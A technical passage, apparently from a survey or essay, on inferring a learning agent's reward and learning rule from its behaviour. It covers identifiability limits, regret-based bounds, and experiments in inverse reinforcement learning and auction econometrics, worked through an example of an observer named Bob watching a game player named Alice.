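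Xie then replaced each learner's rewards with those of another learner and left the choices unchanged. The typical probability of the observed choices fell from 70% to 9% under the true rule, but only from 68% to 56% under the language model. The language model had predicted the choices almost as well as the true rule, but its predictions depended far less on rewards. An observer who used such a model as the learning rule would have trouble inferring the reward, since very different rewards would lead to nearly the same predictions. Bob can't repeat the swap with Alice, because he never sees her rewards, but he can do it with simulated learners before he relies on a flexible rule.

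An assumed rule can give an agent's choices a high probability even when it is wrong and the agent's actual rule is simpler. In an example from Wilson and Collins, a model that learns a separate value for each action after each stimulus predicted the choices of a learner that ignored the stimuli better than those of a learner that used the model's own rule. The learner that ignored the stimuli was easier to predict because it chose less randomly. The mistake showed only when they simulated the fitted model, which learned the task much better than that learner had.

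### A correct prediction in the old environment

All these checks compare Bob's conclusions with behaviour in the environment where he watched Alice, so they can't detect an error that matters only in other environments. Suppose the corner opening is worth 1 more to Alice than the edge, and her grandfather always answers it with a move that leads to position X. Bob's inferred reward contains a shaping term with g = 5 for X and 0 for every other position. With γ = 0.9, this term takes 4.5 off the corner opening and adds 5 to every move in X, which is worth 4.5 after discounting, so the two cancel. Bob infers the same reward from each of Alice's updates and predicts her next policy perfectly. Then she plays somebody who never lets the game reach X. The corner opening still loses 4.5 under Bob's reward, but the later 5 never arrives, so he rates the corner 3.5 worse than the edge, while Alice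 still prefers it by 1.

This does no harm if Bob only wants an agent that plays well against the grandfather. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly distinguishes imitating an agent, which only requires inferred preferences that help the imitation, from understanding what it wants, which requires correct ones.

To test whether the reward applies elsewhere, Bob could infer it from Alice's games against her grandfather and then predict how her play will change against a new opponent. This would also test his assumption that she learns the same way in both settings, which may be wrong too. Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins argue in *What do reinforcement learning models measure?* that researchers too often assume the results of fitting learning models carry over from one task to another, despite evidence that they may not. If Bob's prediction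 failed, he would know that he couldn't rely on his reward with the new opponent, but not whether the reward or the learning rule caused the failure.

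## Can the learning rule be inferred together with the reward?

An observer can't infer both the learning rule and the reward from behaviour alone. Any behaviour is consistent with many combinations of the two, and preferring simple explanations doesn't single out the true one. The observer needs something more, such as tasks in which it knows the reward, or the assumption that learners get better at achieving what they want. Experiments show that such additions help, although the agents in those experiments were not learning.

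### Splitting a policy into planner and reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies an agent with a fixed policy. It describes the agent by a reward and a planner, the function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and mistakes. An observer knows the agent's exact policy in every state and tries to infer the reward and the planner from it.

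The learning rule and the reward cannot be inferred together from the observed policy alone. A planner that returns this policy whatever the reward is reproduces it exactly, so the policy excludes no reward.

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the same kind of planner can return the observed policy in each of them. Caution doesn't help an assisting agent much either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues on agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy the assisting agent adopts, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward.

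The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann list three pairs that fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy | 0 everywhere |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the agent takes in each state, 0 for the others |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the agent takes in each state, 0 for the others |

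The first kind of agent has no preferences behind its actions. The second kind takes the actions it most prefers, and the third takes the ones it least prefers.

All three pairs in the table are absurd, but they are also short. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's length by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward in any fitting pair produces the policy, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each pair in the table needs only that program and a few extra lines of code, so it is about as short as a fitting pair can be. Counting the program's running time as well doesn't rule out the planner that ignores the reward.

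Every explanation also has a reversed version. If we change the sign of the true reward and have the planner change it back before it starts, the new pair produces the same behavior and is only a couple of minus signs longer. For example, if Alice is an expert who wants to win, the claim that she wants to lose and is consistently terrible at losing explains her games equally well and almost as briefly.

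Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is longer than the absurd ones, so a preference for short explanations would count against it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true planner would have to contain the size of every such effect. Judgements about which choices are irrational also differ between cultures and even change within one person over time, so any particular judgement contains information that the behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann call these arguments "mostly qualitative" and leave the conclusion as a conjecture. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and one can invent a language in which the true pair is the shortest.

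### Extending the argument to a learner

According to a footnote in the same paper, the state can include the agent's whole history. This is enough to cover an agent whose policy changes as it learns. The version for learning rules below is an extension, not a theorem from the paper.

Let h be the states and actions so far. (The rewards along the way follow from these and the reward function r.) A learning rule f(r,h) gives the next policy. Suppose Alice's true rule is f\* and her true reward is r\*. Choose any other reward r′ and define a new rule

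f′(r,h) = f\*(r\*,h) for every r.

Then f′(r′,h) = f\*(r\*,h) for every history h, so an Alice with the rule f′ and the reward r′ would play exactly as the real Alice does, including in games she hasn't played yet. If any learning rule is allowed, every sequence of policies fits every reward.

The rule f′ can be her true rule with her true reward built in, rather than a recording of her play. Under f′, she would update as though a capture were worth 1 and a corner 2, whatever her reward was.

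The reversed explanation also applies to learning rules. If we define f⁻(r,h) = f\*(−r,h), then f⁻ with the reward −r\* produces the same policies as f\* with r\*. For example, changing the sign of the reward changes the sign of the return and its gradient, so gradient ascent on the return under r takes the same steps as gradient descent on the return under −r.

The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* excludes this by assumption. Changing the sign of every ηₜ and of ω would leave the predicted policy changes, ηₜGₜω, the same. But Ramponi and colleagues keep the learning rates above a positive floor ε, which rules out a learner that descends and so assumes that Alice moves towards what she wants. Without this requirement, the alternating procedure could end with either sign. In the earlier example, Bob started from equal positive rates and settled on weights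 of 1 for captures and 0.5 for corners. Starting from rates of −1 would give him −1 and −0.5, with an equally perfect fit.

### What watching the learning adds

A record of learning excludes some explanations because one rule has to account for every update. Suppose Alice opens on the edge in game 1 and in the corner by game 50. No fixed reward makes the edge best in game 1 and the corner best in game 50, so she can't be an agent that always picks the opening with the highest immediate reward. For the same reason, she can't be one that always picks the lowest. Both explanations are possible only if the reward can depend on the history, for instance by giving 1 for the edge in game 1 and 1 for the corner in game 50.

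If Bob restricts himself to a narrow family of rules, a learner can even reveal part of its rule along with its reward. Take the learner from the earlier two-action example that keeps a share 1 − w of its old policy and gets a bonus for randomness. Its log-odds of choosing A over B follow

new log-odds = (1 − w) × old log-odds + w × G,

where G is the reward gap divided by τ. Bob sees −2.20, −0.60 and 0.20. The changes are 1.60 and 0.80, and their ratio is 1 − w, so w = 0.5. Putting this back into the equation for the first update gives G = 1. Three policies have given him both the rule's one unknown parameter and the reward gap in units of τ. Had he waited for the learner to become an expert, he would have found G but not w.

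But Bob has assumed the form of that equation. A person with no preference between A and B might drift, after each round, halfway towards a fixed tendency to press the nearer key. If that tendency had log-odds of 1, she would go through the same three policies. The reversed explanation also fits unless Bob assumes that τ is positive. Watching someone learn narrows the choice within a family of rules, but the rule that ignores the reward and the reversed rule can always predict the same behaviour as Bob's equation.

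The simplicity result also holds for the extension. Once the state includes the history, a learner is an agent with a single fixed policy over histories, so the proof about short programs applies unchanged. The rule that ignores the reward is still among the shortest explanations, and the reversed pair is still only slightly longer than the true one. If Bob's record is short, a literal recording of it may be shorter than the true explanation. For example, five policies over two actions can be stored as five numbers, which take less space than a program for Q-learning. A literal recording gets longer as the record grows, but the true rule with the reward built in stays the same length.

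The claim that the true explanation is longer than its rivals holds less well for learners than for planners. A simulated Q-learner in a small grid has a rule of a few lines and a reward of a few numbers, and there is no reason to expect a much shorter explanation of its behaviour. For such a learner, the true pair is probably about as long as the absurd ones. For people, the argument about biases applies to learning at least as much as to planning, since a true rule would have to include the strength of each person's habits and how fast they forget, but nobody has proved the claim in either case.

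### How much the argument proves

The theorems are hard to dispute, but one can dispute how much they matter. People infer what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. A critic can reply that if a few widely shared assumptions are enough, an observer can make them too, and the theorems don't show that they are hard to write down. For example, the assumption that Alice gets better at what she wants takes one line to write and rules out the possibility that she is trying to lose.

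This reply works well against absurd explanations, but less well when two plausible explanations lead to the same behaviour. For example, a man who keeps telling his friends that he will give up smoking lights a cigarette every evening. He may want the cigarette, or he may have a habit that he would rather lose, and people who know him well can disagree about which it is. If we assume that people mostly do what they want, we would conclude that he wants the cigarette, perhaps wrongly.

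Still, many plausible rival rules lead to different behaviour in some situations. Sugawara and Katahira could tell a habit from unequal learning rates in simulated data, because the two affect choices differently over many rounds. The no-free-lunch argument understates what an observer can infer when it has a short list of candidate rules that lead to different behaviour in situations it can observe. The argument is correct, though, that behaviour alone can't supply the list, however much of it the observer sees.

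A critic can also question the simplicity result. An observer who weighs explanations by their length would still give some probability to the true pair if it is only a few lines longer than the shortest, and a little outside information could then favour it. To defeat a preference for simplicity outright, Armstrong and Mindermann would have to show that the true pair is clearly longer than its rivals, which they did not prove. But the reversed pair is nearly the same length as the true one, however long that is, so some outside information is always necessary.

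### Known rewards and a near-optimal start

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two ways of supplying that information. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator in random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator planned optimally. Two overvalued immediate rewards, but only one of these foresaw its later temptations. One looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged how reliably their moves would work. The other six planned in the same ways but chose their actions by softmax.

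The observer saw 8,000 complete policies, each from a different task. It modelled the demonstrators' planning with a neural network built to imitate value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, and adjusted the network and the rewards by gradient descent. In one method, it knew the rewards in 7,000 tasks, trained the network on those, and inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. In the other, it knew no rewards. It first trained the network to copy simulated optimal agents, on the assumption that the demonstrators were close to optimal, and then adjusted the network and rewards together to fit the demonstrators.

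Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by the return of an agent that plans optimally for it, as a percentage of the maximum. They also measured how well the planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's actions after the grid's walls had moved.

| What the observer does | Average score, all 12 demonstrators | Actions of the optimal demonstrator predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal planner | 67.0% | 61.3% |
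| Assumes a softmax planner | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Fits planner and reward together, from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Fits planner and reward together, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row shows the no-free-lunch argument in practice. Fitting everything at once gave the best predictions of any method but recovered almost none of the reward. The reward score was 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the fitted reward barely depended on what they did. The network had probably learned a planner that ignores the reward. Known rewards and a near-optimal start each raised the score by more than 80 points. Prediction accuracies are low throughout partly because several actions are often equally good.

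Shah and colleagues were nonetheless disappointed, because replacing the network with an exact planner gave a score of 98.1% when the demonstrator was optimal, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards. They conclude that the inaccuracy of a learned planner outweighs the benefit of adapting to unknown biases. Their appendix supports a more favorable view of learned planners. The exact planner averaged only 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators, because it scored 8.7% on two of those that chose by softmax. On one of these two, the softmax version of the optimal demonstrator, the learned planner scored 91.4%. The learned planner therefore scored about 11 points lower than the exact planner when the fixed assumption was right and about 83 points higher when it was badly wrong.

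An observer might do the same for learning rules by starting with a standard rule such as Q-learning and adjusting it to fit. The experiment gives some reason to hope this would work, but each demonstrator followed one fixed policy per task, and the observer saw that policy in full.

Both the near-optimal start and positive learning rates correspond to the assumption that the learner improves. This assumption rules out the reversed explanation, in which the reward is −r, because a return that rises under r falls under −r. It doesn't distinguish a preference from a habit that happens to be rewarded. The next section discusses a stronger version of the assumption, that the learner's regret stays low.

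### More evidence from tasks with known rewards

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) infers people's beliefs about their environment from how they act in tasks with known rewards. A player who keeps crashing may want to crash, or may misunderstand the controls. The method assumes that the player chooses actions by softmax and would do well if the environment worked as the player thinks it does. Once it has inferred the player's beliefs, it can hold them fixed and infer rewards in new tasks.

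Reddy and colleagues simulated players in a 7-by-7 grid who had the arrow keys mixed up. A standard IRL method could not recover the players' rewards when it assumed their beliefs were correct, but it recovered them accurately when given the inferred beliefs. Reddy and colleagues also tried inferring beliefs and rewards simultaneously with a variant of an existing algorithm, which did better than chance but much worse than inferring beliefs first and then rewards. They note that their own algorithm could in principle run without known rewards, but that learning the right beliefs then usually becomes too hard.

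Known rewards don't help much in inferring an agent's beliefs if there is only one task. If a player has a single target, the belief that every key leads to it would explain any key presses. Reddy and colleagues found that beliefs became easier to infer as the number of tasks rose, because one set of beliefs had to explain how the player pursued several targets.

They also tested the method on 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to one of nine landing sites. The observer saw five attempts per site from each person. Players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it does, and the program used this inferred belief to translate their key presses into the moves they seemed to intend. With this help they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). This is rare evidence from real people, but it concerns beliefs,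 and the experimenters had set the goals. Reddy and colleagues also assumed that beliefs stay the same over time. They gave players a short practice period and varied the order of the assisted and unassisted games so that improvement with practice, which an observer of learners would want to study, would not distort the comparison.

In the newer *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The network learns from examples of behaviour whose rewards are known. On the benchmark of Shah and colleagues, it came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a goal or move an object to one. In some tests the arm reached for a point offset from the goal, in the extreme case its mirror image, and agents trained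 on the inferred rewards still did nearly as well as possible. The network could correct for the error because the arm made it consistently. An arm that reaches for the mirror image resembles an agent that pursues the opposite of its reward, and labelled examples are enough to reveal the error.

The method also worked when the demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm pointed towards the target without touching the object. An agent trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress towards the goal.

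This took a lot of data, with 1,280 tasks, 100 demonstrations of each, and 10,000 states per task labelled with their reward. In a harder test, where the arm circled a wrong position, agents with the full data scored 0.93 on reaching and 0.78 on moving an object, with 1 meaning arrival at the goal. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task, those scores fell to 0.50 and 0.02. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method does as well as the behaviour allows if the behaviour in training and in use comes from the same distribution.

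All three methods need the agent to follow the same rule in tasks where the reward is known and in tasks where it isn't. The tasks with known rewards can't test this, since a rule that is ordinary in those tasks and reversed in all others would fit just as well. This is a concern for learners because Eckstein and her co-authors warn that fitted learning parameters often fail to carry over from one task to another.

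### Several learners with one rule

Bob might assume that Alice and her cousin learn in the same way but may want different things. If the two have the same history but then follow different policies, their shared learning rule must depend on the reward, because a rule that ignored it would give them both the same next policy.

Assuming that both agents share a learning rule doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, because both may want the opposite of what they seem to want and use a rule that moves them away from it. Shah and colleagues make the same point about a demonstrator that plans in the same way in every task. Other relabellings also remain possible. If every reward were replaced by another according to a fixed code, and the shared rule decoded it, the agents would behave the same way. A preference for simple rules counts against complicated codes, but not against reversing the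 sign of the reward.

People with the same rewards can behave differently. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models two people who have the same goals but different beliefs about the environment. It recovers the same reward from both because it assumes a model of how beliefs affect choices. Without that assumption, an observer could infer that they have different goals.

There is a little evidence that one model of beliefs can fit different people. Reddy and colleagues assisted each Lunar Lander player using beliefs inferred from earlier participants' unassisted play. When they later inferred the beliefs from that player's games alone, they got the same model. This is encouraging, but it comes from only 12 people and one game.

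### Visible outcomes and interventions

In a board game, Bob can see who wins. If Alice repeats an opening after a win and drops it after a loss, he can fit her learning rate and exploration together from her choices and their outcomes, as psychologists do when they pay people for correct answers. He then knows which outcomes change her play and how quickly. He still can't tell whether she likes those outcomes, because an Alice who disliked winning and repeated what she disliked would play the same way. To rule that out, he has to assume that learners repeat what they like. He also can't learn the scale of her rewards, for the same reason that reward sensitivity couldn't be separated from randomness in Huys and colleagues' task.

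Bob can learn more by changing Alice's reward than by only observing how she learns. Suppose Alice makes an update in which only corners affect the reward, and the relevant policy parameter changes by 0.5. From this alone, Bob can't tell whether she has a low learning rate and a strong liking for corners or a high rate and a weak liking. He then offers her a sweet, which he knows is worth 1 to her, for each corner, and she meets the same situation again. The table shows the parameter change that each explanation predicts, which is the learning rate times the total weight on corners.

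| Explanation of the first change | Change predicted with the sweet |
|---|---|
| Rate 0.25, corners worth 2 | 0.75 |
| Rate 1, corners worth 0.5 | 1.50 |
| Rate −0.25, corners worth −2 | 0.25 |
| Her updates ignore what she wants | 0.50 |

All four explain the first change perfectly, and a single intervention is enough to tell them apart. In general, the learning rate is the extra change divided by the value of the sweet, and the weight can then be calculated from the rate.

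Bob's calculation assumes that the sweet is worth what he thinks, that its value adds to that of the corner, and that her learning rate is the same both times. If she finds the offer insulting, or learns faster because she is paying more attention, he will get the wrong answer. Still, it is easier to be confident that a child likes sweets than to be confident about her whole learning rule. The example is a calculation, not an experiment, and in practice Bob would also have to estimate small policy changes from a limited number of games.

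If the learner is a program, the observer may be able to read its code. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who decides to stay in the game. She may want money and believe that she will win, or she may want to please her opponent by letting him win and believe that she will lose. Staying in fits both accounts, but the programs that could produce it differ. One estimates the chance of winning from the cards and stays in when it is high, and the other estimates it from the opponent's behaviour and stays in when it is low. Reading the code would show what she wants, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. A human brain has no variable names, so most of the problem there is working out what the variables mean.

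### Fitting the rule and the reward of a learner

Recent work on joint inference keeps some part of the model fixed. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) infers an agent's goal together with the history of its beliefs. It lists every combination of goal and starting state, then reweights each one by how likely it makes the agent's next action. The starting probabilities and the function that turns goals and beliefs into actions are given in advance.

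Methods for agents that are actually learning assume more in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* assumes that the update rule and the learning rate are known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) reconstructs a reward without assuming its form, using the successive estimates of several agents that learn one after another. However, the agents all follow the same gradient algorithm, and the observer knows both this algorithm and the distribution of their starting points. The 2020 method of Ramponi and colleagues still comes closest to inferring a learner's rule and reward together, but it fixes the form of the update, and leaving the learning rates free can make the reward weights impossible to determine.

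Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the work that learns a person's biases from data treats the person's policy as fixed over time. To learn agents' learning rules the way Shah and colleagues learned planners' biases, an observer would need records of many agents learning tasks whose rewards it knows, and a model of learning flexible enough to fit them. The model's predictions would also have to depend strongly on the rewards, unlike those of Xie's language model.

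## What can be inferred without assuming a particular learning rule?

Bob can avoid assuming a particular learning rule for Alice by assuming only how well she does. For example, he might assume that over 1,000 games she lost at most a certain total amount of reward compared with always playing her best opening. He doesn't need to know how she updates, how fast she learns, or why she tries other openings. But he usually gets a range of possible rewards instead of a single one.

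### From regret to a range

The total that Alice loses in this sense is her regret. Bob thinks her regret after T games is at most f(T). She is a no-regret learner if f(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows, as it does when f(T) = √T. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes low regret as a kind of lower bound on rationality, because an agent that always chooses the best response has no regret, and simple algorithms can also achieve low regret.

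Take the record of 950 games with opening A and 50 with opening B. Let g be A's advantage, the difference between the average rewards of the two openings. If A is better, Alice lost g in each of the 50 games where she played B. If B is better, she lost |g| in each of the 950 games where she played A. With a limit of √1000 ≈ 31.6,

50g ≤ 31.6, so g ≤ 0.63, and

950|g| ≤ 31.6, so g ≥ −0.03.

A's advantage is therefore between about −0.03 and 0.63. Bob's earlier estimates from this record, from 0.12 to 0.59, each assumed a particular exploration scheme, and all fall within this range.

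Assuming low regret rules out the explanation that Alice wants the opposite of what she seems to want. If A's true advantage is 0.3, her total regret is 15. If she had wanted the reverse, it would be 285, far more than Bob allows. But low regret alone can never show that Alice strictly prefers A. However small the limit, an advantage of zero is always in the range, because someone who doesn't care which opening she plays has no regret whatever she does.

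The result depends heavily on f. Hartline reviews exponential weights, an algorithm that makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its past payoffs. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a learning rate suited to the length of the task, the algorithm's regret over 1,000 rounds is at most 2√(1000 ln 2) ≈ 53. With that limit, A's advantage could be anything from −0.06 to 1.05. An advantage can't exceed 1, so this gives Bob no useful upper bound. The guarantee also assumes that the learner finds out after every round the payoff each action would have given. Alice sees only the result of the opening she played, so a cautious observer would allow for even more regret.

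### What a no-regret learner reveals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for any no-regret learner. In each round, an observer names a reward function before the learner acts. The observer's error for that round is the true reward lost by taking the action that is best under that function.

In the first round, the observer guesses. In every later round, it assigns a reward of 1 to the action the learner took last and 0 to all the others. Anyone acting on these estimates would repeat the learner's actions one round late, so their total loss after the first round would be at most the learner's regret, f(T). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first guess adds at most 1 to the error, so the total error is at most 1 + f(T).

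With 1,000 games and f(T) = √T, the bound on the total error is 32.6, or about 0.03 per game. Individual guesses can still be wrong. For example, if Alice happened to play B in her last game, the observer would then name B as her favourite. An observer who must give one final answer can choose the action it has named most often. With |A| actions, it must have named that action in at least T/|A| rounds, so the action can fall short of the best one by at most |A|/T times the total error.

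For tasks with several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a limit of |S| + f(T) for an observer that names the learner's last action in each state, where |S| is the number of states. This strategy is safe only in states that the learner visits. Suppose a coin toss at the start sends an agent into one of two rooms that it can't leave. A learner that would do well in either room has low regret, but the observer sees it in only one. An agent that follows the observer's guesses could land in the other room and lose reward in every round.

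The full reward can't always be inferred, because the learner described earlier that always takes the same action may strongly prefer it or be indifferent. With two actions, its reward could be (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5), which are 0.71 apart. Any guess is at least 0.35 from one of them, and watching for longer doesn't help because the learner never does anything else. Any method's total error can therefore grow in proportion to T. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the same is true for predicting how a softmax agent with the learner's reward would choose.

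This is a worst case. Alice did play B 50 times, which gave Bob a ceiling of 0.63. But 9,000 more games without returning to B would only raise the floor to −0.01 and wouldn't lower the ceiling.

### Averaging the choices of a softmax learner

To recover the full reward, the observer needs a learner that keeps choosing worse actions, and chooses them less often the worse they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also study a learner that chooses by softmax with a fixed, known β. It estimates every action's reward, and its errors add up to at most f(T) over T rounds, where f(T) again grows more slowly than T. The estimates may change in any way that satisfies this limit, so the observer still doesn't need to know the update rule.

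The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and finds the reward for which a softmax agent would choose with those frequencies p(a):

R(a) = (1/β)[ln p(a) − average of ln p over all actions] + constant.

For Alice's record with β = 5, this gives A an advantage of 0.59, the same as the earlier softmax calculation. The new result is that the estimate converges to her true reward even though she was still learning.

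The proof splits the error into two parts. The frequencies differ from the learner's average probabilities because of chance, and the average probabilities differ from those of a fully informed softmax agent because the learner's estimates were wrong at first. Both differences shrink as T grows. The observer then has to turn probabilities back into rewards, which magnifies errors about rare actions. Let κ be the smallest probability of any action, either in the record or for the fully informed agent. With 95% probability, the error in each reward is at most about

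(2/(βκ)) √(2 ln(40|A|T)/T) + f(T)/(κT).

With Alice's 1,000 games, β = 5, κ = 0.05 and f(T) = √T, this limit is 1.8, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. After 100,000 games with the same frequencies, it is 0.21. The limit guaranteed by the theorem is loose, since chance alone typically shifts the estimated advantage by only about 0.03 in 1,000 games.

| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Softmax learner whose estimates converge |
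|---|---|---|
| The best action | Proved, with total error at most 1 + f(T) | Conjectured |
| How a softmax agent with this reward would choose | Impossible in general | Conjectured, with total error of order β√(\|A\|T) for one state |
| The full reward | Impossible in general | Proved, if β is known |

The observer can recover this learner's full reward, so the averaging result already implies a weaker version of the conjecture about the best action. If every inferred reward is within e of the true one, choosing the best action under the inferred reward loses at most 2e. But that error contains the factor 1/κ, which can grow exponentially with β, while the conjectured limit grows only in proportion to β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also leave open whether their results carry over to rewards that vary at random.

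If the observer assumes the wrong β, only the scale of the answer changes, as in the earlier softmax calculations. Assuming β = 2.5 instead of 5 doubles A's inferred advantage from 0.59 to 1.18.

A β that changes during learning causes larger errors. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and a learner chooses at random for half the record and then by softmax with β = 10. The true gaps between adjacent values are equal, but the averaged frequencies make the first gap look about 70 times as large as the second. This matters because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues note, β would have to rise over time for softmax to model exploration.

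A wrong convergence rate is less harmful because the averaging formula doesn't contain f. If the learner's estimates converge more slowly than the observer assumes, the observer gets the same answer, but its error may be larger than the observer claims. Suppose Alice has β = 5 and a true advantage of 0.59 for A, but for her first 200 games she believes the reverse. After 1,000 games she has played A about 77% of the time, and the formula gives an advantage of 0.24. After 10,000 games it gives 0.52. If her estimates never converge, the formula recovers what she believes about the openings, which may be wrong.

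### Bidders in advertising auctions

Economists inferred preferences from low regret a decade earlier, using the auctions in which search engines sell advertising positions. In a generalised second-price auction, advertisers bid an amount per click, higher bids generally win better positions, and each advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The search engine knows the bids but not what a click is worth to each advertiser. Economists usually inferred these values by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which every bidder's strategy is a best response to the others. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assumed instead that advertisers have low regret compared with the best single bid in hindsight.

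Let v be an advertiser's value per click and ε the average regret per auction. For any other fixed bid b′, the search engine can calculate how much the advertiser's average number of clicks and average cost would have changed, ΔP(b′) and ΔC(b′). The advertiser's regret is at most ε if, for every b′,

v·ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε.

Higher bids would have won more clicks, so they give an upper bound on v, the value of a click to the advertiser. Lower bids would have won fewer, so they give a lower bound. Suppose a higher bid would have won 5 more clicks per 100 auctions and cost 6 more, and a lower bid would have lost 5 clicks and saved 4. If the advertiser has no regret, v is between 0.8 and 1.2. If we allow a regret of 1 per 100 auctions, the range widens to between 0.6 and 1.4.

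Unlike in Alice's game, the data can contradict the assumption. If the higher bid would have cost only 3 more, an advertiser with no regret would have to value a click at no more than 0.6 and at least 0.8, which is impossible. The smallest regret that fits is 0.5 per 100 auctions, which gives v = 0.7. When Nekipelov and colleagues need a single estimate, they use the value with the smallest possible regret, measured as a share of the best achievable profit. The method can infer this much from a weak assumption because the observer knows the auction's rules and the other bids. The only unknown is how much each advertiser values a click, and the payments in money fix the scale of that value. Bob doesn't know what Alice would have won with another opening, or what winning is worth to her.

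Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of Bing data from nine advertising accounts that changed their bids often. In a typical account, the bids on about 30% of the listings (individual ads with their own bids) were consistent with almost no regret. For the other listings, the smallest regret consistent with the bids was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40% of the best achievable profit, which suggests that many bidders were still learning. Bids averaged about 60% of the inferred values. Nobody outside the companies knew the true values, so this test can't show how accurate the estimates were.

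### People with known values

*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) compared inferred values with true ones. In the experiment, 120 people in groups of five bid in simulated advertising auctions for 25 minutes, with a new auction every second. Each person was assigned a value per click of between 21 and 45 coins. Half of the people were told their value, and the others had to work it out from their earnings. To infer each person's value, the observer took their bids from the last 750 auctions, tried every value from 1 to 60, and chose the one that gave those bids the least regret.

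The experiments on inverse reinforcement learning from learners lack this sort of test with real people. The bidders changed their bids more and more often as the game went on, even when bidding their true value was always best. Yet their regret fell over time, as the method requires.

In the auctions where truthful bidding was best (VCG auctions), the regret method's typical error was 23.37% of the true value. Averaging a person's bids, the standard method for that auction, gave 23.38%. In the generalised second-price auctions, the regret method's error was 25.51%, compared with 28.94% and 30.60% for two methods that assume some form of best response or equilibrium. Only the difference from the method with 30.60% error was statistically significant. So the weaker assumption didn't reduce accuracy here, but it didn't clearly improve it either.

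All the methods did badly for people with low values. People with the highest value lost less than 6% compared with their best fixed bid, while those with the lowest value lost more than half. The low-value players should have accepted the worst positions, but they kept overbidding, as if they valued clicks more. As a result, the regret method's estimate of the lowest value in the second-price auctions averaged 137% of the true value. Dividing these estimates by 1.37 helps, but Nisan and Noti could calculate that factor only because they knew the true values.

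A better remedy is to treat candidate values that imply less regret as more likely, instead of choosing only the value that implies the least. The same two researchers develop this approach in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017). On both their auction data and a set of experiments with two-player games, they found it consistently more precise than choosing the least-regret value, and more precise than equilibrium methods. The approach adds back an assumption about people's mistakes, but a much weaker one than a learning rule.

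Lomys and Magnolfi, in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, extend the approach to auctions and online marketplaces where the agents are AI programs. Their method also uses the rate at which the programs' regret shrinks, so they, like Bob, need an assumption about f.

### Choosing one answer from many

All these methods produce a feasible reward set, which contains every reward compatible with the behaviour and the assumptions. For problems with several states, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) builds such a set from several imperfect demonstrators. The observer specifies how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible return, and keeps only the rewards for which every demonstrator stays within its limit.

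Their demonstrators have fixed policies, but an observer could treat the stages of one learner's progress the same way. Suppose Alice first plays A and B equally often, and Bob assumes she loses at most 0.2 per game on average. Then A's advantage is between −0.4 and 0.4. Later she plays A 99% of the time, and he assumes an average loss of at most 0.01. This stage alone gives a range of −0.01 to 1. Together, the two stages give a range of −0.01 to 0.4, with the upper limit coming from the early stage and the lower limit from the later one.

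Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set, and they show when a new demonstrator is sure to shrink it. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 20 combinations of state and action and the new one spends 30% of its time on others, this guarantee requires its declared loss to be below 0.3/20 = 0.015, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1. With enough such coverage, the set can come close to the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. By contrast, they construct cases where methods that fit one softmax model or one ranking to all the demonstrators keep a fixed error. However, a reward that is equal everywhere always remains in the set, so the observer needs another way to choose among the rewards.

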